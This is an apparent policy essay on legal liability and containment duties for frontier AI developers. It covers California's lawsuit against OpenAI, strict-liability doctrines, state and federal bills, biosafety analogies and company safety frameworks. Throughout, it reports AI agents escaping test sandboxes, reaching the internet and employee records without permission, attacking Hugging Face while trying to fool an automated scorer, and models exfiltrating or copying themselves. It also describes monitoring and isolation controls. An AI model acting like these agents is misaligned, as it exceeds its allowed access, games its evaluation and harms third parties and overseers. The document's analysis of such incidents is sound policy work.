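| California's attorney general | OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Injunction, abatement of the nuisance, penalties, restitution and surrender of profits |

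Bonta does not have to show that the state itself lost money, and can ask for more than the nonprofits can. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that the complaint also covers earlier incidents at RubyGems, a library of software packages, and at the Wikimedia Foundation. In some of the incidents, agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27.

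Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesman said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. That is a poor legal defence, even if it may be a good political point. Other companies' similar failures do not excuse OpenAI's, but they could help it show that its precautions were normal for the industry.

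Accounts differ on when OpenAI learned that it had lost control. The state's complaint repeats OpenAI's claim that it found out only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's technical report describes an internal alert on 19 July, after which OpenAI contacted Hugging Face. Both accounts reflect poorly on OpenAI, because Hugging Face had announced the intrusion three days before the alert.

The penalties may be small. They are $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and the state has sued two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted a violation for every customer OpenAI had misled.

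The nuisance claim could cost OpenAI more. A public nuisance is an interference with a right shared by the community, such as the use of a river or a road, and a court can order whoever created it to fix it. California used this law against three makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million towards dealing with the paint in people's homes. The claim resembles the administrative liability in the Supplementary Protocol, but Bonta has to persuade a judge first, and it's uncertain whether a series of separate break-ins interferes with a public right.

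Other authorities are looking into the incidents. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about Hugging Face, according to Axios. Florida, which had already sued OpenAI in June, asked a court in September to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight. Senator Josh Hawley has opened an investigation. The FBI had not announced one by late September, and its director, Kash Patel, suggested that it would concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes, Tucker reports. If it does, it is unlikely to pursue the developers for accidents in testing.

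None of the three Californian lawsuits seeks damages for Hugging Face, which has the most obvious claim. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said at the end of July that the company would not take legal action for the time being. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that he instead asked for the public release of the agents' records and $100 million worth of computing power to help Hugging Face's users build cyber defences. No settlement between the companies is publicly known. Hugging Face can still sue, but a claim under the federal hacking statute must be filed within two years of the attack or of the discovery of the damage, which gives it until July 2028.

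## Should a developer be liable however careful it was?

A developer that took every reasonable precaution would normally defeat a negligence claim, even if its model escaped and did serious harm. Under strict liability it would have to pay anyway. German and Swiss law already hold laboratories that work with modified organisms strictly liable. English and American courts have long imposed strict liability for a few things that are dangerous when they get loose, but no court is known to have applied those rules to an AI model.

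### Dangerous things kept on land

In the early 1860s John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found disused mine shafts under the site and failed to seal them. When the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not been careless himself, but in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) the House of Lords held him liable. Under the ruling, anyone who collected something on their land that was likely to do harm if it escaped was liable for the damage its escape caused, however careful they had been.

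English courts have since narrowed the rule. After *Transco v Stockport* (2003), a claimant has to show that:

- the defendant kept something on its land that would be exceptionally dangerous if it escaped
- keeping it there was an extraordinary use of the land
- it escaped from the land
- it did a foreseeable kind of damage to land or property in which the claimant has an interest

A data centre running a model that can break into other companies' networks might meet the first two conditions, at least while the developer tests the model with its safeguards off. Ordinary training is a weaker case, because a half-trained model with no tools can do very little outside the building.

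Victims of a breakout may struggle to meet the escape condition, because the weights never leave. In *Stannard v Gore* (2012), a fire at a tyre business spread to the building next door. The Court of Appeal held that the business was not strictly liable, partly because the fire had escaped rather than the tyres. A developer could similarly argue that only commands had left its building. Self-exfiltration fits the rule better, since a working copy of the dangerous thing gets out.

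The damage condition is even harder to meet. The auctioneers in the first Pirbright case also relied on *Rylands*, and lost because they had no interest in any land that the virus could have reached. A company whose records an agent copied from rented servers would have the same difficulty. The nearest old case about signals is also discouraging. Current leaking from a Cape Town tramway had disturbed messages on an undersea telegraph cable. In 1902 the Privy Council accepted that the rule could cover escaping electricity, but refused to apply it to interference with unusually sensitive equipment.

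A thief's involvement would usually defeat a claim under *Rylands*. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), the owner of a building was not liable when a malicious stranger blocked a washbasin and left the tap running, which flooded the premises below. Australia's High Court abandoned the *Rylands* rule in 1994 and brought such cases under the law of negligence.

### Wild animals

The law on wild animals is simpler for victims. Under England's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a dangerous species is liable for the damage it does, and the victim need not prove carelessness or an escape from land. A species is dangerous if people in Britain do not commonly domesticate it and either its adults are likely to do severe damage unless restrained or any damage they do is likely to be severe.

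Courts judge whether an animal is dangerous by its species, not by the individual animal's temperament. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog frightened a circus elephant, which knocked over a booth and injured the people inside. The judge accepted that the elephant was about as tame as a cow, but still held the circus liable. A similar rule for AI would cover every model above some level of hacking ability, however well it had behaved in tests. Legislators would have to define the "species" and keep redefining it as models improved.

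The old rule for tame animals may suit AI better in one respect. A dog's keeper was strictly liable only after learning that the particular dog was dangerous. Under that rule, OpenAI would have become strictly liable at some point between late May 2026, when staff first saw agents reaching the internet without permission, and 5 July, when they found that agents had taken over an internal service. The rule's weakness is that it favours keepers who fail to notice early signs of danger.

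English and American law differ on how long a keeper stays liable after a wild animal escapes. In England the last keeper stays responsible until somebody else becomes the keeper. The American Law Institute, whose *Restatements* summarise American case law, takes the view that liability continues after an escape but ends if the animal returns to its natural state in a place where the species is native. This exception would cover a fox that rejoins the local foxes, since it adds little to the danger the neighbours already live with, but not a lion loose in Ohio.

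Models that anyone can download are the internet's closest equivalent to native animals. An escaped model that is no more capable than those adds little to the existing danger, whereas one far more capable adds a new danger, as an escaped lion does. If courts adopted the American rule for AI, a developer's strict liability would end once public models caught up with the escaped one. That is a sensible reason to end liability, but the developer would be strictly liable to the victim of an early attack and not to the victim of a later attack by the same copy.

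The Animals Act also has no defence for a stranger's interference. If a thief steals a tiger and it mauls someone, the owner is still one of its keepers. A developer whose weights were stolen would therefore be in a much worse legal position under this rule than under *Rylands*.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts turned the idea behind *Rylands* into a broader rule about abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. In *Luthringer v Moore*, a Californian case from 1948, a pest controller filled a basement with hydrocyanic acid gas, which escaped into a pharmacy and poisoned a man who worked there. The state's Supreme Court held the pest controller liable without proof of carelessness.

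Many states, including California, weigh six factors from the second *Restatement of Torts*.

| Factor | Does training or testing a frontier model meet it? |
|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Probably, for hacking tests with safeguards off. OpenAI has admitted losing control more than 80 times in testing |
| The harm is likely to be great | Not on the record so far, though it could be with more capable models |
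| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Disputed |
| The activity is uncommon | Few companies train frontier models, but very many people use them |
| The place is unsuitable | Perhaps, if the test machines have a route to the internet |
| The danger outweighs the value to the community | Unlikely while courts see AI as useful |

The shorter test in the third *Restatement* (2010) requires that the activity create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common usage. An official comment explains that an activity, such as supplying a town with electricity, can be in common usage even if only one company does it. Developers would argue that models reaching millions of customers are in common usage too, but this argument would not help them much with an internal research model that has no customers.

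"Physical harm" means injury to people or damage to tangible property, so the test would not cover most of the harm in the 2026 incidents. It would cover injuries caused by a model that disabled a hospital's equipment.

The main dispute is likely to be over reasonable care. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v American Cyanamid* (1990), a railway wanted the shipper of a toxic chemical to be strictly liable for a leak from a tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused, reasoning that nothing in the chemical's nature had caused the leak. He thought somebody had probably caused it by failing to maintain or inspect the car, and that negligence law could deal with such carelessness.

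The test breakouts resemble the leaking tank car in that more care might have prevented them. Anthropic could have checked that the contractor's environment was offline, and OpenAI could have stopped its tests on 5 July. The risk is much harder to remove from an agent that works for customers, because it needs internet access to be useful and no training method reliably prevents it from exceeding its instructions. Strict liability therefore seems to fit everyday deployment better than the laboratory accidents that made it a public issue.

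### What negligence leaves out

Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston has made the fullest case for strict liability, beginning with a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk. He argues that courts in negligence cases look for a missed precaution and rarely ask whether a company should be building or running a system at all when nobody yet knows how to make it safe. As a result, other people bear the harm that remains after the company has taken reasonable care.

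Suppose a developer takes every reasonable precaution before a test, and there is still a 2 per cent chance that the model will break out and do $50 million of damage. On average, the test costs outsiders $1 million. If the test is worth $700,000 to the developer, it will go ahead under a negligence rule, because it expects to pay nothing for the damage. Under strict liability it would expect to pay $1 million, so it would cancel the test or find a safer design. The developer, which knows the most about its own model, would have to estimate the chance of a breakout, and the court would not need to.

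A commentary from LawAI, a research institute on AI law, makes the same point in economic terms. Companies do too much of an activity when other people bear part of its cost, so strict liability would not be "some unfair imposition" on developers.

Strict liability also lets a victim win without proving what went wrong inside the company. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) observe in *Catastrophic Liability* that many AI laboratories disclose too little about their testing and safety measures for outsiders to establish who should be liable. Weil also told Bloomberg, in remarks that Stanciuc reports, that an agent can do something that would be a crime if a human did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), Weil argues for changing the law so that companies answer for both their systems' conduct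 and catastrophic risks.

### Making near misses expensive

Strict liability does too little to discourage developers from risking the largest disasters. A company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, and after a large enough disaster there may be no working courts. To address this, Weil's 2024 paper proposes that courts award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, in smaller cases where the same conduct could have caused a catastrophe. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance.

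In an invented example, a developer's testing programme has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $100 billion more than the company could pay. The expected uncompensated loss is $100 million. The programme also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing, for the same underlying reason, a minor break-in that costs a victim $5 million. To make the developer bear the full expected cost, a court would have to add $1 billion in punitive damages to the $5 million whenever the minor break-in happened.

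The calculation depends on numbers nobody has. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000, the right award would be $100 million, but lawyers for the two sides could easily disagree about that chance by a factor of ten or more. It is also unclear which incidents count as near misses. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got deep into its systems, but they were trying to fool an automatic scorer and issued their destructive cloud commands only as simulations.

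American law would be an obstacle as well. Most states allow punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or something similar, and Weil wants to drop that requirement for these cases. In *State Farm v Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is 200 times the compensation. Weil's supporters could point to *TXO v Alliance Resources* (1993), in which three justices compared the award with the harm the defendant's conduct might have caused. That would help, but the plaintiff would still have to persuade the court that the disaster had been a real possibility.

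### A model bill for catastrophes

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a draft bill that any American state could adopt. The bill declares developing, training and releasing a frontier model an abnormally dangerous activity, so courts would not have to apply the *Restatement* factors.

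A frontier developer would be strictly liable if its model caused any of the following:

- 100 or more deaths
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

Deaths and injuries count if they come from a single event or build up over 12 months from one developer's models. This would matter if a model copied itself, because victims could add together the harm done by hundreds of copies.

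The bill places this liability only on developers. It exempts cloud hosts, deployers, users and universities, although other laws could still apply to them. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, each is liable for the whole loss and can recover a share from the others. A contract that makes someone else cover the developer's liability under the bill is void. As under California's AB 316, developers cannot argue in their defence that the model acted autonomously.

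The Future of Life Institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), compares frontier AI development to blasting and storing explosives, and argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside a laboratory they cannot access.

The bill applies even if the developer was not running the model at the time, so it would cover a copy that had exfiltrated itself and probably a stolen one. If the developer published the weights, it is liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, and only for five years after release. A company that lost its weights could therefore be liable for longer than one that published them. This gives developers a strong reason to guard their weights, but the difference in liability is odd if the eventual harm is the same.

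None of the 2026 incidents described so far comes close to these thresholds. For smaller harms, the Future of Life Institute offers a companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, under which a victim would have to show that the model was defective. The court would consider, among other factors, whether the developer's security was good enough to prevent exfiltration of the weights. The developer must keep test records and logs for six years, and a court may draw conclusions against it if they are missing. The developer can avoid liability by proving that somebody else altered the model in an unforeseeable way and that the alteration caused the harm. The bill calls every frontier model a "product", but it is unclear whether that is enough to cover a research model the developer never supplied to anyone.

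### Objections and replies

A common objection is that strict liability would make developers pay for other people's crimes. A criminal who uses a model to attack a bank chose to do it, and most manufacturers do not pay when somebody misuses their products. A second publication from LawAI replies that criminals are hard to deter and seldom have much money, while developers have the most control over whether a powerful system falls into the wrong hands. The objection is strongest when a customer misuses a model that the developer runs and monitors competently, and weakest when a model escapes and acts on its own, because no criminal is involved. Theft of a model falls in between, and basing liability on the quality of the developer's security seems fairer in that case than holding the developer strictly liable for everything the thief does.

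People who publish open weights object that they cannot monitor, repair or recall a downloaded model, so strict liability would make them insure activities they cannot see. Some would stop publishing, and users might turn to foreign models whose makers are harder to sue. The reply is that a publisher knows all this before releasing the model and can test it first. The institute's five-year limit and foreseeability requirement also lighten the burden.

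Small companies worry that they could not survive a single claim. The institute's bill exempts them by covering only developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations in a training run. It would also exempt a company that trained only models with 27 billion parameters, the size of the one that copied itself through four countries in Palisade Research's demonstration, even if those models were good at spreading. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token of text. If a model of that size were trained on about 36 trillion tokens, as Alibaba's earlier Qwen3 models were, it would need about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a seventeenth of the threshold. Alibaba itself would be covered if it had trained something much larger, since the test applies to the developer and not to each model.

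Some critics fear the effect on the whole industry. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that a federal liability bill would set back American AI and the economy, and Republican senators at a hearing in September 2026 stressed competition with China. LawAI's commentary argues that making companies pay for the harm they cause encourages responsible innovation. Both sides are guessing about the size of the effect. A narrower worry, which is easier to assess, is that companies might test less if strict liability applied only to testing. The largest incidents happened in tests meant to find out how dangerous the models were, and the public benefits from those tests even when the developer doesn't. To avoid discouraging them, strict liability would have to apply equally after release, so that skipping a test would be more expensive than running it.

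Strict liability could also encourage companies to hide incidents, or not to look for them. This is partly offset because victims would no longer need to prove carelessness, so a report of what engineers knew and when would be less damaging. But the report would still connect the model to the harm. Weil's punitive damages would make the incentive to hide incidents much stronger, since admitting to a $5 million break-in could cost a developer $1 billion. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the opposite approach, in which developers get immunity from liability in return for outside audits and disclosure. Immunity encourages openness but takes compensation away from the victim. A heavy penalty for concealment would encourage openness while still letting the victim claim compensation.

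Other critics think negligence is good enough. Ryan Calo told Axios that it can push developers towards stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. He is probably right about mistakes like failing to check an environment. His argument is less convincing for a self-exfiltrated model, because there may be no settled practice to measure the developer against and no known precaution that would have worked.

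The case for direct regulation rests on a 1984 analysis by the economist Steven Shavell, who argued that liability works poorly when the company could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit, and that regulation works poorly when the regulator knows less about the risk than the company does. All three conditions apply to frontier AI. A regulator could stop a dangerous test before anyone was hurt, which no lawsuit for damages can do, but it would depend on the developer for most of its information. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators want both a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. Liability and regulation are compatible, and the institute's bill expressly preserves the powers of state regulators.

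### The White House position

The Trump administration also favours liability, but under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that AI would be safest if its creators were "liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reports. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. President Trump has added that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On 29 September the White House announced that AI executives had signed safety commitments, which Trump called "morally binding".

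Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may not be strong enough. Bessent's sentence fairly describes strict liability, but not the current law, under which a careful developer often owes nothing. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, praised the common law at the Senate hearing as flexible enough to deal with new situations, but still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

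### Bills in the states and Congress

New York's A8833, which Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced in June 2025, would make developers of large models strictly liable for injuries to people who were not using the model (BillTrack50, *NY A08833*, 2025). This would suit escapes well, since victims of an escaped model are nearly always bystanders. Because many legal wrongs depend on the wrongdoer's intent, the bill includes presumptions about an AI system's mental state (LegiPlex, *New York Assembly Bill A08833*, 2025).

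Rhode Island lawmakers have taken up the same idea in a 2025 Senate bill (S358) and a 2026 House bill (H8052). The Senate bill would have applied when a model did something that would be negligent, a deliberate wrong or a crime if a competent adult had done it. The developer would not have been liable if a user, or someone who had modified the model, intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. This exception addresses the objection about paying for other people's crimes, but someone harmed with stolen weights would get nothing from the developer.

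US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court. The Drug & Device Law Blog (2025) lists four grounds for a claim. A victim could argue that the developer designed the system carelessly, carelessly failed to warn of its dangers, or broke an express promise about it. The fourth ground is strict liability, which applies if a defect made the system unreasonably dangerous. Developers would be the main defendants. Deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorised changes, but could seek dismissal if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

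The act may not cover a model that escapes from a laboratory. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the act imposes strict liability for dangerous defects present at deployment. A developer could argue that it never deployed an internal research model.

Hawley's later bill with Senator Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, deals with hacking. Roll Call describes it as making companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, with criminal penalties for hacking. Stanciuc describes a lower standard, under which developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Recklessness is much harder to prove than a failure to take reasonable steps, but a careful developer would not be liable under either standard.

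Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act (in full, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, according to Targeted News Service) goes further. It would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would also make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

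| Bill | Who is liable | For what harm | Standard | Defences and limits | Copy outside the developer's systems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York A8833 | Developers of large models | Injuries to non-users | Strict | Users cannot claim | Probably |
| Rhode Island S358 | Developers of large models | Injuries to non-users | Strict, if the act would be a wrong in a human | A user or modifier intended or could have foreseen it | Yes if it acts on its own, no if a thief directs it |
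| AI LEAD Act | Developers, sometimes deployers | Harm to businesses or consumers | Negligence, warranty, or strict for dangerous defects | Defect must exist at deployment | Doubtful if the developer never deployed the model |
| Hawley–Murphy | Developers and users | Hacking by agents | Recklessness or lack of reasonable limits | Careful design or deployment | Probably, if the design was at fault |
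| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm their agents do to others | Strict | Reasonable care is no defence | Depends on whether the copy is still the developer's agent |
| Institute's catastrophe bill | Frontier developers | Catastrophes only | Strict | Five-year limit for published weights | Yes |

The answers in the last column are partly predictions, because most of these proposals focus on a model that a company has released or an agent that somebody is using. A legislature could remove the doubt with one sentence making the developer liable for harm done by any copy that left its control without its consent, wherever the copy runs. It would still have to decide whether a thief's own decisions limit that liability.

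As of early December 2026, none of these bills is known to have become law. The AI LEAD Act went to the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2025. Early October reports differ on whether Hawley and Murphy had formally introduced their bill or only announced it. Both proposals would have to start again when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Trahan has released hers only as a discussion draft. New York's bill was back in committee in January 2026 and will lapse at the end of the year unless the legislature passes it. The Senate negotiators' draft would override state AI laws, possibly including any strict liability rule a state had adopted by then.

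Illinois has considered a bill, SB 3444, that would instead limit lawsuits against frontier developers over "critical harms", which include the death or serious injury of 100 or more people and at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would qualify only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. OpenAI supports the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). SB 3444's thresholds are close to those in the Future of Life Institute's bill, so a developer that had been careless but not reckless could be fully liable for a disaster in one state but not liable for the same disaster in another.

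## What containment must a developer have in place beforehand?

Frontier developers mostly decide for themselves how securely to contain a model, and the American laws of 2025 and 2026 largely require them to publish those decisions and keep to them. Before growing modified bacteria, by contrast, a European laboratory must show how it will contain them. The developers' freedom matters for liability because a court needs a standard of care to judge whether a developer was careless.

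### How laboratories contain modified organisms

The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) governs the "contained use" of modified micro-organisms, meaning work behind barriers that limit their contact with people and the environment. It covers bacteria, viruses and cells in culture but not whole animals. Its duties fall on the "user", the person or organisation responsible for the work.

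The user first assesses what harm the organism could do, how severe and likely that harm is, and what the work involves, then assigns the work to one of four classes. If the user is unsure which class applies, the user must use the stricter measures unless the authority agrees there is enough evidence for weaker ones. The class determines the precautions and how much say the authority has.

| Class | Risk | Examples of laboratory measures | Before the work starts |
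|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Protective clothing, steam steriliser on site | Notify the authority once, for the premises |
| 2 | Low | Restricted access, treatment of contaminated waste | Notify the authority of the work, and wait up to 45 days if the premises are new to this class |
| 3 | Moderate | Separate laboratory, filters on outgoing air | Get written consent, which can take 45 or 90 days |
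| 4 | High | Airlock, filters on air in both directions, showers | Get written consent, as for class 3 |

The containment class depends on the activity as well as the organism. The same bacterium may need stronger containment if the user grows it on a larger scale or with equipment that releases fine droplets into the air. A rule for AI could also depend on the activity, because a model with its safeguards off and internet access is more dangerous than the same model answering questions in a chat window.

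If a failure of containment could seriously endanger people or the environment outside, an emergency plan must be in place before work begins, and the bodies that an accident would affect must receive information about the plan without having to ask. The user has to review its precautions periodically, and immediately if they are no longer adequate. National authorities organise inspections and can suspend or end the work if new information changes the assessment of the risk. After an accident, the user must inform the authority at once. The directive sets no penalties, so the penalties for a breach depend on national law.

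Two of these rules would have helped in 2026. A similar rule would have required OpenAI to reassess its sandbox immediately and tell an authority about the change in risk when it found on 5 July that agents had taken over its package service. The directive also requires a notification for each set of premises. Under a similar rule, someone would have had to describe the contractor's test environment in which Claude had an open internet connection. The notification alone would not have closed that connection, but an inspector might have tested it.

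The United States relies more on conditions attached to funding. The National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, first issued its guidelines on modified DNA in 1976. An institution that accepts NIH money for such research must follow them in all its work of this kind, including projects that others fund. The lead researcher makes the first assessment, and a committee at the institution reviews it and sets the containment level, also from 1 to 4. At least two committee members must come from outside the institution. The NIH can suspend or end funding if an institution breaches the guidelines.

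A private company with no NIH money can ignore the guidelines unless another rule applies, although many companies follow them voluntarily and some cities require them to. Separate federal laws cover certain dangerous pathogens regardless of who funds the work. A funding condition would have little effect on frontier AI developers because they raise most of their money from investors and customers. The government could attach containment rules to its contracts with them, but a company could avoid those rules by declining the contracts.

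### Protecting the weights

A developer has to stop people from taking a model's weights and stop the model from acting where it should not. A laboratory similarly locks its freezer so that no one takes its samples, and filters its outgoing air so that nothing dangerous escapes.

The best-known standard for AI deals mainly with theft. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attacker it should withstand. Level 1 should stop an amateur with about $1,000, and Level 2 a professional hacker with about $10,000. Level 3 should stop criminal groups and insiders with perhaps ten people and $1 million. Level 4 should withstand the ordinary operations of the most capable intelligence services, with 100 people and $10 million, and Level 5 their top-priority operations, with 1,000 people and $1 billion. RAND thought Level 5 was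 not yet achievable and would probably take at least five years and help from governments.

The levels are recommendations, so a developer can adopt, adapt or ignore them. They also classify human attackers by staff and budget, which is a poor fit for an agent already running inside the developer's network. Some precautions, such as limiting the data that can leave a building, help against both human attackers and agents. But even perfect protection against theft would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face.

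### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary, and its July version was the fourth revision in five months. Earlier versions tied lists of controls to levels of model ability. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy includes security at roughly RAND's Level 4 only in its recommendations for the industry, where it applies to models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons or that could automate AI research.

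Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a good argument for a common legal standard. It also means the policy does not commit Anthropic to the level of security it thinks such models would probably need.

Anthropic's policy treats the model as a possible attacker. It includes plans for AI monitoring of "insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)" and calls for evidence that models will not sabotage the company's work. But none of its four capability thresholds is specifically about hacking or self-copying. An early version had a threshold for models that could replicate autonomously. In October 2024 Anthropic reduced it to a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing, because it no longer thought the level of ability it had first considered required its next tier of security.

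Anthropic's chief executive and its "responsible scaling officer" decide whether precautions are adequate. The company publishes risk reports every three to six months. These reports cover internal models only if they pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. That includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, but might not include one that it only tests. Anthropic's policy requires outside review in limited cases, chiefly when a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information. An outside firm also checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its procedures, but not whether the procedures work.

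Anthropic has been more specific about its controls on access to weights. In 2024 it planned to require more than one person to approve access, replace permanent permissions with temporary ones, and use fake weights as bait for intruders. These are sensible precautions, and most would also make self-exfiltration harder.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, rates dangerous abilities as High or Critical. A High rating requires security controls, and safeguards before release. Only a Critical rating requires safeguards during development, which is when the largest breakout on record happened. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the time of the revision, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to a Critical model.

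This question became pressing in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI treated the uncertain case as the more dangerous one, as the European rule for laboratories also requires, but it makes that decision alone. An internal group advises, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees them.

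A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. It covers released models, and internal models only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. Its measures against insider threats include running models in isolated environments, with outgoing connections restricted by default. OpenAI published the framework in May 2026, the same month its agents first got around those restrictions.

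Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses capability levels. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies precautions as part of normal development, before a model reaches the most serious levels. The April 2026 version raised the security standard for misuse risks to "Level 2+", which is RAND's Level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. An analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, supports the higher standard but criticises the governance section as thin, with decisions still resting on the company's own judgement.

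The main weakness of these frameworks is that none of the three companies needs an outsider's permission to run a test. Like the companies, European laboratories classify their own work, but the European authority checks the classification, can change it, and has to consent in writing before the riskiest work starts.

### What OpenAI changed in August

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused research runs in which models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company then paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

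OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any code that a model writes. It has redesigned its network so that breaking into one service should not by itself give an agent a route to the internet. It has also removed some services that many tests shared, reduced standing permissions, and begun using its own models to attack its defences. The strictest rules apply to Astra and to all work involving hacking, whichever model does it. The European approach is similar in that it classifies the activity as well as the organism.

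OpenAI has also widened its monitoring, which before the attack was concentrated on internal coding agents and the most advanced training runs. Detectors now inspect the internal activity of its more capable models during any training or testing that involves tools. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which can alert staff. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

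According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), by November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses that involved tools and had concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. A class 4 biosafety laboratory likewise has filters, airlocks and showers because any one of them might fail.

The changes address the route the agents took in July, when a shared package service connected supposedly sealed machines to the outside. The 2007 leak of foot-and-mouth virus at Pirbright also happened through a shared supporting system. The old drains there were part of the containment because they carried waste that still held live virus to its final treatment, but they were in poor repair.

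OpenAI can reverse its new rules whenever it likes, and nobody outside the company has a legal duty to check them. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough, like those nuclear operators write. This requirement would come close to the European system of prior consent if an authority could read the document and refuse consent.

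### Security duties in AI law

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Act's code of practice is voluntary guidance on how to meet these binding duties. Under the code, a provider sets its own security goal and names the attackers it is defending against. It must also guard against insiders, which the code expressly says include a model that exfiltrates itself.

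Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office can demand documents and test models. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt this will be enough for agents, because the act leaves so much to industry and because supervision needs technical expertise that governments struggle to pay for. As with incident reporting, the act probably does not cover an American research model that its developer does not intend to release.

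California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but does not set a required level of security. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against outsiders and its own staff, and how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of internal use, though there is no routine inspection.

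New York's RAISE Act has similar duties, but it also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

| Standard | Who sets the level? | Internal research models? | Is the model a possible attacker? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU contained-use directive | User, subject to the authority | Yes, for organisms | Organisms may spread by themselves | National inspectors | Suspension, and penalties under national law |
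| NIH Guidelines | Researcher and committee | Yes, for organisms, at funded institutions | Organisms may spread by themselves | Committee and NIH | Loss of funding |
| RAND's levels | Whoever adopts them | If the developer chooses | Mainly human attackers | Nobody | Nothing |
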